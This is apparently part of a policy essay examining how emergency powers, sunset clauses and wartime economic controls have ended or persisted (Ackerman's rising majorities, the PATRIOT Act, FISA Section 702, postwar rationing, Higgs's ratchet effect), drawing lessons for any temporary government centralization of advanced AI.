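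During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. The statute lets a minister extend the declaration month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and the state of disaster lasted for more than two years. Its powers were narrower than those of a full emergency, so the government was not cheating the constitution. But strict limits in an emergency clause give a government a reason to use a less strict law when one is sufficient.

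### A larger majority each time

Bruce Ackerman, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed in 2004 to take the South African idea much further. His proposal dealt with emergency detention after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 per cent majority, the two after that 70 per cent, and every further extension 80 per cent.

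Suppose an emergency begins on 1 January in a country with a 400-seat legislature, where the governing party has 230 seats and everybody votes.

| Vote | Continues the emergency until | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government needs | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Early March | 201 | 0 | 200 |
| Early March | Early May | 240 | 10 | 161 |
| Early May | Early July | 280 | 50 | 121 |
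| Early July, and every two months after | Two months at a time | 320 | 90 | 81 |

The government can start the emergency alone, but by July it needs the votes of more than half of the 170 opposition members to continue it. Ackerman expected this to affect the government's behaviour from the first day, since mistreating opposition members could lose it votes it would need later. Legislators who disliked the emergency would also find it easier to end it. They could vote for it in the first panic, when it would pass anyway, and later say that they had supported it twice and would not do so again.

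A legislature can judge an emergency only if it knows what is happening. Ackerman therefore proposed giving opposition parties a majority of seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, with full and immediate access to documents. The governing party would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. He preferred these checks to an absolute limit like Poland's, where an emergency can last 90 days and parliament can extend it once, by 60. If the danger is still real after 150 days, he thought, a government will break the law and set a precedent for other governments to do the same.

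Such a rule could have made a difference in Turkey. After the failed coup of July 2016, parliament approved a three-month emergency and renewed it seven times. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party and the nationalists who supported him had won 357 of the 550 seats at the previous election, enough for a renewal at 60 per cent (330 votes) but not at 70 per cent (385). Under Ackerman's timetable, the emergency would have ended after about four months unless other parties agreed to continue it. The government might not have obeyed, though. Within days of the coup attempt, the authorities had arrested two judges of the Constitutional Court.

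Critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) objected to the fashionable talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. A related worry, which Ackerman himself took seriously, is that officials who have emergency powers will find emergencies to justify using them. The lawyer Oren Gross opposed creating such powers and argued that officials who must break the law in a crisis should do so openly, then face punishment unless the public chooses to forgive them. This keeps emergency exceptions out of the law, but it assumes that the public will still be able to punish the officials. Ackerman responded to the wider debate in a second essay, *This Is Not a War* (2004), which again warned of a permanent and broad destruction of fundamental rights.

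Another difficulty is that by July, 81 of 400 members can end a state of emergency that the other 319 consider necessary, or demand concessions for letting it continue. Ackerman could accept this because he had a limited danger in mind. He argued that terrorists might kill very many people but would not replace the government, so the greater long-run threat was a state that kept its emergency powers. He acknowledged the old argument that when the state's survival is in danger, limits may deprive a government of the tools it needs. He also doubted that any legal design would hold if attacks continued for years. Those who want to centralize AI usually have a danger to the state's survival in mind, and expect it to last for years.

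MacAskill's interim treaty has no rule for what happens if talks on a replacement fail, and rising majorities could still provide one. Suppose that, as in Ackerman's scheme, extending the treaty took a simple majority the first time, 60 per cent the second and 70 per cent the third. The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could win the first extension alone but would need another 8 per cent for the second. For the third, even the nine founders together, with 67 per cent, would need votes from other countries. This would give outsiders a growing say, provided that the project still needed their consent for anything.

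### Separating the declaration from the power

A Roman consul could name a dictator but could not name himself. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino considered this separation a central feature of the Roman design. The body that declares an emergency should not also exercise the emergency powers, because a government could then give itself power simply by saying that the situation is grave. Friedrich Hayek had made the same point in a passage that the Mises Institute quotes. He found it plausible that whoever can proclaim an emergency and suspend the constitution is the real sovereign, but only if that person also gets to use the powers.

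Formally separating the power to declare an emergency from the use of emergency powers is not enough. India's president signed the 1975 proclamation and Gandhi's government used the powers, but the president was acting on her advice. The declaring body needs its own information and its own reasons to refuse, and it must be able to meet. When President Yoon Suk-Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demanded this. He sent soldiers to the Assembly's building, but enough members got inside to vote, and the attempt was over by morning. The clause worked because people outside the government could still physically obstruct it. The Israel Democracy Institute credits large crowds, the efforts of parliamentary staff and hesitation within the security forces.

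Most of the AI arrangements in the previous section fail this test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Secretary of Commerce both make the finding and issue the order. A company could more easily accept such an order if someone other than the Secretary had to confirm every few months that the danger still existed.

### Do emergencies do the damage?

Single cases can show how a clause fails but not how often, so researchers also compare countries. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of this work. They score each constitution on how hard it is to declare an emergency (who declares it, who must consent, and on what grounds) and on which powers the executive gains (to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press). In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), they counted at least 137 countries that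 had at least one emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments declare emergencies more often where doing so is easier, which supports Ackerman's interest in procedure.

Governments do not always obey stricter procedures, however. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Violations were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and more common where governments needed the consent of a second chamber than where they did not. Governments may evade demanding rules, or more rules may simply give them more to break. Unlawful emergencies were also more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies,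 and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour.

The best-known estimate of harm to democracy comes from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The 2019 version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the figure at 59 per cent, so the size of the effect depends noticeably on the analysis. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney explained that they took 54 cases of serious democratic decline from ratings by country experts, matched them with records of declared emergencies, and allowed for differences in economic development and inequality.

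A 75 per cent increase can still leave the risk small. Fifty-four declines in sixty countries over 43 years is a rate of roughly 2 per cent per country per year. If that were the risk without an emergency, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and most years under emergency rule would pass without a serious decline. But 86 per cent of the declines that did coincide with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

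We cannot conclude from these figures that the emergency caused the decline. Leaders declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble, and those who want to escape constitutional limits have an extra reason to declare one. In Turkey, for example, Erdoğan's government used a state of emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, and it changed the constitution while the emergency was in force. Yet Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the start of the country's democratic decline to 2011, five years before the coup attempt, and argues that the emergency accelerated it. This fits the fever comparison in Lührmann and Rooney's earlier title, since they describe emergencies as a symptom of a sick democracy that may also make it sicker.

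Natural disasters partly avoid this problem, because politicians don't choose when they happen. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared after natural disasters. If emergency powers were harmful by themselves, emergencies declared after disasters should have done some damage too, so the result suggests selection. The result isn't conclusive, because governments responding to a flood rarely need the powers to detain and censor, which do the most harm to democracy.

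Bjørnskov and Voigt found worse outcomes in their own work on disasters, which used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and controlled for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, and governments in those countries violated people's physical safety more as disasters grew worse. They suspect that leaders use disasters as a pretext. But they found no clear difference between countries that declared an emergency and those that did not, which is hard to explain if using the powers causes the harm. Countries with permissive constitutions may be worse governed in other ways. The sample also includes autocracies, which may be why its results are so much worse than Peltz's.

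These studies measure deaths, rights, legality and democratic decline. The clearest gap is that they leave out how long governments took to give the powers back. Peltz finds that abuse is less likely where a country has an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency rules. An AI emergency would be among those that most need such checks, because it would almost certainly be man-made and the government that declared it might have helped build the systems involved.

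## Sunset clauses in emergency and security laws

Many emergency and security laws have a sunset clause, or renewable end date, so their history shows how long governments keep exceptional powers. The clause requires supporters of a power to gather the votes for it again, so anyone able to block a bill can let the power expire by doing nothing. Otherwise, the law stays in force until opponents gather enough votes to repeal it, which in the United States takes both houses of Congress and usually the president.

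The difference is greatest where many people can block a bill. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can normally pass a renewal. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can stop most bills.

Fear of blame, however, pushes legislators towards renewal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a serious attack next year is 1 per cent with a surveillance law and 1.1 per cent without it. Letting the law lapse adds a tenth of a percentage point. But a legislator who voted for the lapse can expect blame for any attack that follows, because nobody can prove that the law would not have prevented it. Her risk of blame is therefore 1.1 per cent, eleven times the risk she added. If she votes to renew the law and an attack happens anyway, few voters will blame her for renewing it. She may well renew a law she considers nearly useless. Legislators deciding whether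 to end central control of AI would have the same worry about an accident.

### Temporary laws that became permanent

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It kept an end date for the other two, which covered roving wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and the FBI's power to obtain business records under section 215. A "lone wolf" power from 2004, for watching foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group, had the same end date. Congress extended these three powers four times between 2009 and 2011.

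Their position weakened after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored them the next day but banned the bulk collection. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and a renewal bill failed after President Trump threatened to veto it. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before then. So three powers did expire, but only after more than eighteen years, and most of the original sixteen are still law.

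Britain's record is worse. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The powers were to last six months, but Parliament renewed them, debated them every year, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. For more than a decade the Labour opposition voted against renewal and lost, because the government had a majority. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary who introduced the Act, wrote in his memoirs that he would have been horrified to learn in 1974 that it would still be law almost twenty years later.

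The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary law with permanent powers that covered all kinds of terrorism. A Labour government passed the Act two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the violence that had justified the temporary law. By then the police and the courts had worked with such powers for 25 years, and ministers could present them as a normal part of the system.

### Emergencies that the president renews alone

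According to Little, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis in 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended them and made new emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them.

Congress also gave itself the power to end any emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep (Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026). In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, by 245 to 182 and 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended the emergency under the original Act. Instead, Trump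 vetoed the resolution, and only 248 House members voted to override him, short of the 286 needed.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act by 24 June 2026, and at least 47 were still in force, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, and the total depends on how one counts several declarations whose renewal is unclear. Of the 34 emergencies that had clearly ended, presidents revoked 32, in several cases just to merge one emergency into another. One expired for lack of renewal, a year after the president had declared a replacement. Congress ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

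The oldest emergency dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Trump extended it for another year in November 2026 because, according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), relations with Iran were not yet normal and the government was still carrying out agreements signed in January 1981.

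Presidents declared most of these emergencies to impose sanctions on foreigners, and Congress often wants the sanctions too. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations for other purposes before 2019, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Presidents have since used the Act more freely. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, and Diamond notes that he renewed it in January 2026 without further explanation. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, including those based on an emergency over trade deficits, but he renewed that emergency in March.

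Each of these emergencies expires within a year unless the person who holds the power extends it, which requires only publishing a notice. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would likewise let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to extend orders restricting an AI model.

### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the day before.

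Congress faced the usual pressure to renew. In April the House rejected a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, and Congress extended the section only to the end of the month, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House then passed a 45-day extension by 261 votes to 111. As that ran out, the office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) pressed Democrats to renew the programme with the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary approaching. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued more cautiously in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). He didn't think the lapse was a horrific risk, but he called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero, a standard that would rule out letting any security power expire.

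Congress accepted the risk for two reasons. Members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, and had enough votes to make renewal difficult. Then, when a compromise was close, Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the section while he was Trump's choice.

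The agencies also lost almost nothing from the lapse in June. A court approves the surveillance for a year at a time, and had last done so in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing orders in effect until they expire. Companies still have to hand over messages, and one that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center used this to answer warnings that surveillance would "go dark". Members could therefore vote against renewal without causing an immediate gap, which probably made the vote easier.

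*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the section was still expired on 20 November, but that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Supporters of the programme have been looking for ways to avoid this requirement. In early June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to find other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising it.

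The more likely route is a new vote. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Anyone who opposed the surveillance would then have to vote against the defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants renewal before the new Congress meets in January, because he expects the new members to pass a very different version. Advocacy groups have asked Congress to keep renewal out of the defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026).

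Members also know too little to judge the programme. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, but that figure doesn't measure how much the agencies could have learned in other ways. Congress made 56 changes to the programme in 2024, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* found that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures since then mean. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the court's March opinion within 15 days. The government had apparently still not published it ten days after the section lapsed.

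### Laws that did expire

Some sunset clauses have worked as intended. In 1798, fearing war with France, Congress passed one law allowing the president to deport foreigners he considered dangerous and another, the Sedition Act, making it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government. The deportation law expired after two years, and the Sedition Act expired in March 1801, on the last day of John Adams's presidency. The Alien Enemies Act, passed the same summer, had no end date, and the Trump administration used it in 2025 to deport people it accused of belonging to a Venezuelan gang.

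After September 2001, Canada's parliament gave police new powers to make witnesses answer questions before a judge and to arrest people to prevent a terrorist act. Both powers had a five-year limit. In February 2007 the government asked for three more years, and the House of Commons refused by 159 votes to 124. The governing Conservatives had no majority, police had never made a preventive arrest under the law, and three opposition parties voted together. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013, with another five-year limit.

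In Britain, a law passed after the London bombings of 2005 doubled the time that police could hold terrorism suspects without charge, from 14 days to 28. Parliament had to hold a separate vote every year to renew the longer limit. By 2011 police had held only eleven people for more than 14 days, and none since the summer of 2007. The Liberal Democrats, who had long opposed the power, joined the government in 2010, and in January 2011 ministers let it lapse. They also published a draft bill that could restore the 28-day limit in an emergency. This was a good way to address the fear of blame, because ministers could give up the power and still show that they had planned for an attack.

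The Coronavirus Act 2020 is a larger example. It gave British ministers powers over schools, public events and people who might be infectious. Parliament set a two-year limit on most of it, a Commons vote every six months and a government report every two months. The votes put little pressure on ministers, who won the first by 330 to 24 and the second by 484 to 76. Even so, the government dropped some powers early, and most of what remained expired on 24 March 2022. Prosecutors' reviews did expose a serious failure, finding that every charge brought under the Act in its first year had been wrong.

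The Act's good record is partly due to the powers it left out. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns under a 1984 public health law, which has no sunset clause and is still in force. They could therefore let the Coronavirus Act lapse without losing the ability to order another lockdown.

A legislature can also let a power expire and replace it with a similar one in a different law. After September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial under a power due to expire in 2006. Its highest court ruled in December 2004 that the detentions breached the suspects' human rights. Parliament let the power lapse the following March but replaced it with control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day and also applied to British citizens.

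### What real expiry depended on

Famous cases may mislead, because people remember a law that outlived its end date more easily than one that expired quietly. Wider studies are not much more encouraging. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), by Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, concluded that the clauses had seldom produced a serious review. Australia's parliament passed 54 anti-terrorism laws in the decade after September 2001. One let the domestic intelligence agency detain people for questioning even if they were not suspects. That law had a three-year limit, which parliament extended by ten years in 2006. Parliament repealed the detention power in 2020, and the agency had never used it.

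Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states adopted broader sunset laws, which would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen states had already repealed or suspended theirs. The laws lost support because reviewing every agency took a great deal of work and legislators closed few important ones.

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best case for sunsets. It argues that legislators facing a newly recognised risk should normally start with a temporary law, because they will know more when they vote again. This argument suits AI well, but legislators will know more only if somebody has collected evidence in the meantime and is allowed to publish it.

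The table compares the main cases.

| Power | Does it lapse without a new vote? | Separate vote? | Published evidence of use | Organised opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism law, 1974 | Yes | Usually one vote on the package | Regular figures and reviews | Labour, without a majority | Permanent law in 2000 |
| Fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions | Yes | No, one large bill | Little | A minority in Congress | Permanent in 2006 |
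| Three remaining surveillance powers | Yes | Yes, as a group of three | Damaging official findings | Members of both parties, then the president | Expired in 2020 |
| Canada's two police powers | Yes | Yes | No preventive arrests | Three parties with a majority | Expired in 2007, back in 2013 |
| Britain's 28-day detention | Yes | Yes | No use since 2007 | A party in the government | Expired in 2011 |
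| Coronavirus Act | Yes | One vote, but ministers could drop parts | Reports every two months | Few | Mostly expired by 2022 |
| US national emergencies | Only if the president does not renew | Yes | Varies | Rarely two-thirds of Congress | At least 47 in force |

Automatic lapse looks necessary but is not enough, since the British terrorism law had it and still stayed in force for 26 years. Opponents with the votes to block renewal made the clearest difference. A separate vote on renewal helped them because they could reject it without rejecting anything else, and published evidence gave them an argument. But the powers that expired were mostly ones that officials had hardly used or no longer needed, so officials lost little by giving them up. A government with superintelligence would be using it every day and would lose much more.

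Letting existing orders run for nine months after Section 702 lapsed was a reasonable way to reassure legislators, because the surveillance programme would be about as powerful at the end of that period as at the beginning. The same grace period would be dangerous with an AI project whose power was still growing.

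## The end of economic controls after the two World Wars

During the two World Wars, the American and British governments told factories what to make, fixed prices, rationed food and ran whole industries. Most of this control ended within a few years after the fighting stopped, although it went much further than the security laws that legislators have renewed for decades. The exceptions were in the same countries, and one was in the same industry as a control that ended.

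### Factories and railroads after 1918

The financier Bernard Baruch ran the War Industries Board from March 1918. The board decided which American factories got scarce materials first, negotiated prices, and cut the number of designs manufacturers could offer. Baruch's staff began cancelling orders within days of the armistice on 11 November 1918, and the board closed at the end of the year. President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that "we took the harness off" as soon as news of the armistice arrived.

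The board was easy to close because it owned no factories, and many of its officials were businessmen who had companies to go back to. Some of them tried to keep negotiating prices from the Commerce Department, but this failed in the spring of 1919, when the government's own railroad managers refused to pay the agreed price for steel.

The railroads were a harder case, because the government was running them. Wilson had taken them over in the last days of 1917, when congestion was delaying war supplies. Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the companies received a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The act also required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the proclamation of peace.

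That promise specified the successor and the price, but the date of the handover depended on a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the president did not proclaim a separate peace with Germany until November 1921. Under the Act's wording, the government could arguably have kept the railroads until August 1923.

In December 1918 William McAdoo, the director general of the railroads, asked Congress for five more years of government control. He argued that 21 months was too short for a fair test of unified operation or for planning improvements. The railway unions backed the Plumb Plan, named after their lawyer, under which the government would buy the lines permanently and representatives of the public, the managers and the workers would run them. Congress accepted neither proposal, and Wilson returned the railroads on 1 March 1920, more than three years before he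 had to.

By then the government had good reasons to want to give up the railroads. It had raised wages and was paying the guaranteed rent, fares did not cover the cost, and federal control lost more than $1 billion in all. The owners had kept their companies in existence and wanted their lines back. But they did not regain all their old freedom, because the Transportation Act of 1920 gave federal regulators new powers over minimum fares, the building and closing of lines, and the sale of railroad shares.

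### The coal mines, returned once

Britain's government took control of the coal mines in the winter of 1916–17. When the miners threatened to strike in 1919, the government set up a commission under the judge John Sankey, and seven of the thirteen members, including Sankey, favoured public ownership. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, rejected this. Control was due to end in August 1921, but when the price of exported coal collapsed and the government began losing money, it brought the date forward to 31 March. The owners immediately cut wages and locked out about a million miners who would not accept the cut. The dispute lasted three months.

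R. H. Tawney, an economic historian who had sat on the commission, later concluded that Britain had scrapped its wartime controls without seriously considering which were worth keeping. The coal lockout is evidence for his view. If the holder of such controls is losing money, it may give them up too early for the people who depend on what it runs.

In the Second World War the government again controlled the mines while the owners kept their property, but this time the owners did not get control back. Labour won the election of July 1945 with a manifesto that promised to nationalize coal, so ministers broke no promise when the state took over the mines of about 800 companies, with compensation, on 1 January 1947. The mines did not return to private ownership until 1994.

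### Quick and slow returns after 1945

The American government created the War Production Board in January 1942. The board stopped civilian car production the following month and allocated steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers. Within a week of Japan announcing its surrender, the board removed most of its controls on manufacturing. It closed in November 1945 and left its remaining work to a smaller agency.

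Price control lasted a year longer and ended badly. The law behind it expired every June unless Congress renewed it. In June 1946 Congress passed a renewal so weak that President Harry Truman vetoed it, and the controls lapsed. Consumer prices rose almost 6 per cent in July alone. Congress restored some controls at the end of the month, but farmers kept their cattle off the market to wait for better prices, and butchers ran out of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October. In November the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time since 1928, and four days later Truman ended nearly all the other controls. Rent control was an exception, and thousands of New York flats are still under a version of it.

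In Britain, the Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Act 1945 let ministers keep wartime regulations for five years for peacetime purposes, such as fair prices and the fair distribution of scarce goods. A second Act in 1947 added higher productivity and exports to these purposes. After 1950, Parliament renewed the powers a year at a time.

Britain's postwar rationing was a response to real shortages. American wartime aid stopped in August 1945, Britain had few dollars to buy food with, and it had to help feed its zone of occupied Germany. The government rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, although it had not been rationed during the war. Clothes rationing ended in 1949 and petrol rationing in 1950. The Conservatives won the 1951 election after promising to "set the people free", but they did not end the rationing of meat, the last rationed food, until 4 July 1954.

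| What the government controlled | When control ended | Time since the fighting stopped |
|---|---|---|
| US industry, First World War | December 1918 | Under 2 months |
| US railroads | March 1920 | 16 months |
| British coal mines, first time | March 1921 | 29 months |
| US industry, Second World War | Mostly August 1945 | About a week |
| US prices, except rents and a few foods | November 1946 | 15 months |
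| British food | July 1954 | Nearly 9 years |
| British coal mines, second time | Nationalized in 1947 | Private again after 49 years |

### Why most of the controls ended

In most of these cases the original owners were ready to take over. A steel company under the War Production Board still had its managers, mills and customers, so the government only had to stop giving it orders. Industries that the government had paid for had no previous owner to take them back. The government built nearly all of America's synthetic rubber plants during the war and did not sell most of them until 1955. The wartime atomic project went from the army to a civilian agency and stayed under government ownership. A central AI project that absorbed its rivals' staff would resemble the rubber plants and the atomic project more than the railroads. A government that wanted to be able to hand AI back would do better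 to rent the companies' computing power and leave their research teams intact.

Governments also lost money and votes by keeping controls. The railroads and mines ran at a loss, and a beef shortage helped Truman's party lose an election. Control of advanced AI would probably have the opposite effect. The holder might make enormous profits and give voters cheap medical advice and better public services, and few voters would then demand that it give up control.

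When an armistice was signed, everyone knew that same day that the reason for the controls had gone, but an AI emergency may have no such day. In Britain, even a clear end to the war was not enough to end the controls, because ministers had a second reason ready. The 1945 Act justified the controls by shortage instead of war, and no formal event marks the end of a shortage.

### Higgs and the ratchet effect

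The fullest argument that such episodes leave a permanent mark comes from the economist Robert Higgs, in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He calls the mark a ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Lanke (2014), a blog review, quotes the five stages into which Higgs divides each crisis:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
2. In the expansion, frightened citizens demand action. Higgs argues that governments then prefer orders, conscription and price controls to taxes, because these hide the cost.
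3. At maturity, the emergency system runs at full size. Its agencies gain staff and clients, and courts approve powers that later governments can cite.
4. In the retrenchment, the danger fades and the government gives up many of its new powers.
5. Normal growth resumes, but from a higher level than government would have reached without the crisis.

The second half of the last step is important. In a definition from 2011, reproduced in Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs compares government after a crisis with government as it would have been had the crisis never happened. The size of the ratchet is therefore

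R = (actual size after the crisis) − (size at that date without the crisis),

and nobody can observe the second term.

Higgs's publisher, the Independent Institute, summarises the book as an account of crises wearing down the traditional barriers to government growth. The barriers weaken largely because people's ideas change. People who have lived with a control find it less shocking the next time, so a power can come back after it has ended. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt's government modelled its National Recovery Administration partly on the War Industries Board, which had closed more than fourteen years earlier. Roosevelt also shut the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy.

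Official American statistics allow a rough test.

| Federal government | 1916 | 1919 | 1925 | 1940 | 1945 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, % of GDP | 1.5 | 23 | 3 | 10 | 41 | 11 |
| Civilian staff, thousands | 399 | 794 | 553 | 1,042 | 3,816 | 2,071 |
| Top income tax rate, % | 15 | 73 | 25 | 81 | 94 | 82 |
| Lowest income tax rate, % | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 23 | 16.6 |
| Income tax returns, millions | 0.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 15 | 50 | 52 |
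| Pages of rules and notices in the *Federal Register* | none yet | none yet | none yet | 5,307 | 15,508 | 9,608 |

After both wars, government spending as a share of the economy fell by more than nine-tenths of its wartime rise. Government staff and the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, fell by only about three-fifths of their wartime increases. The clearest lasting change was in taxes. In 1948 the top income tax rate was about the same as in 1940, but the lowest rate was almost four times as high, and more people were filing returns than at the end of the war. Congress also kept the system it had introduced in 1943, which required employers to deduct income tax from wages. The war does not explain all of this, because rising incomes also brought more people into the tax.

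These comparisons use the year before each war as the baseline, but Higgs's definition requires a comparison with the trend that would have continued without the war. For civilian staff, the result depends heavily on how that trend is estimated. Staff grew from 239,000 in 1901 to 399,000 in 1916, about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the government would have had 543,000 staff in 1925 without the war. It had 553,000, which makes the ratchet only 10,000 jobs. But nearly all of the pre-war growth came before 1910. Continuing the trend from 1910 gives only 416,000 staff in 1925, and a ratchet of 137,000 jobs. Both baselines are reasonable, and we cannot tell from these figures which is right.

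The economist Randall Holcombe questioned in 1993 whether federal spending shows ratchets at all. Other critics think that Higgs's dislike of government shapes his account, and that he neglects other explanations, such as industrial growth and wider voting rights. Sweden stayed out of both wars, yet its public spending rose from about a tenth of the economy in 1913 to almost a third in 1960. However, the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had found a pattern like Higgs's in British spending in 1961. They thought that wars raised the level of tax people would tolerate.

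Higgs replies that his critics count the wrong things. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2013), he complains that his fellow economists are especially inclined to reject the ratchet hypothesis, and insists that a study of government growth must cover scope and power as well as spending, although they are harder to quantify. This is fair. The Transportation Act of 1920, for example, greatly extended federal power over the railroads at little cost to the budget. But including scope and power also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because anyone who looks hard enough can nearly always find some power that outlived a crisis.

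A new crisis can also begin before the retrenchment from the last one is complete. Hall (2025) extends the model to such "compounded" crises, and she and Christopher Coyne apply this extension to the American nuclear arsenal. The same idea fits the economy as a whole. In 1948, many federal staff worked for a military that was already preparing for a conflict with the Soviet Union, and in 1950 a new war brought the economic controls back.

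Governments gave up the expensive and unpopular parts of their wartime role but kept a tax system that was cheap to run and raised a lot of money. The spending figures therefore give some hope that temporary control over AI would end as promised, but control of advanced AI would have more in common with the tax system, which governments kept.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the Act's original seven parts expire in 1953. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans. The watchdog counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and two lapses in the past forty years, one of about ten months in 1990–91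 and one in the autumn of 2025.

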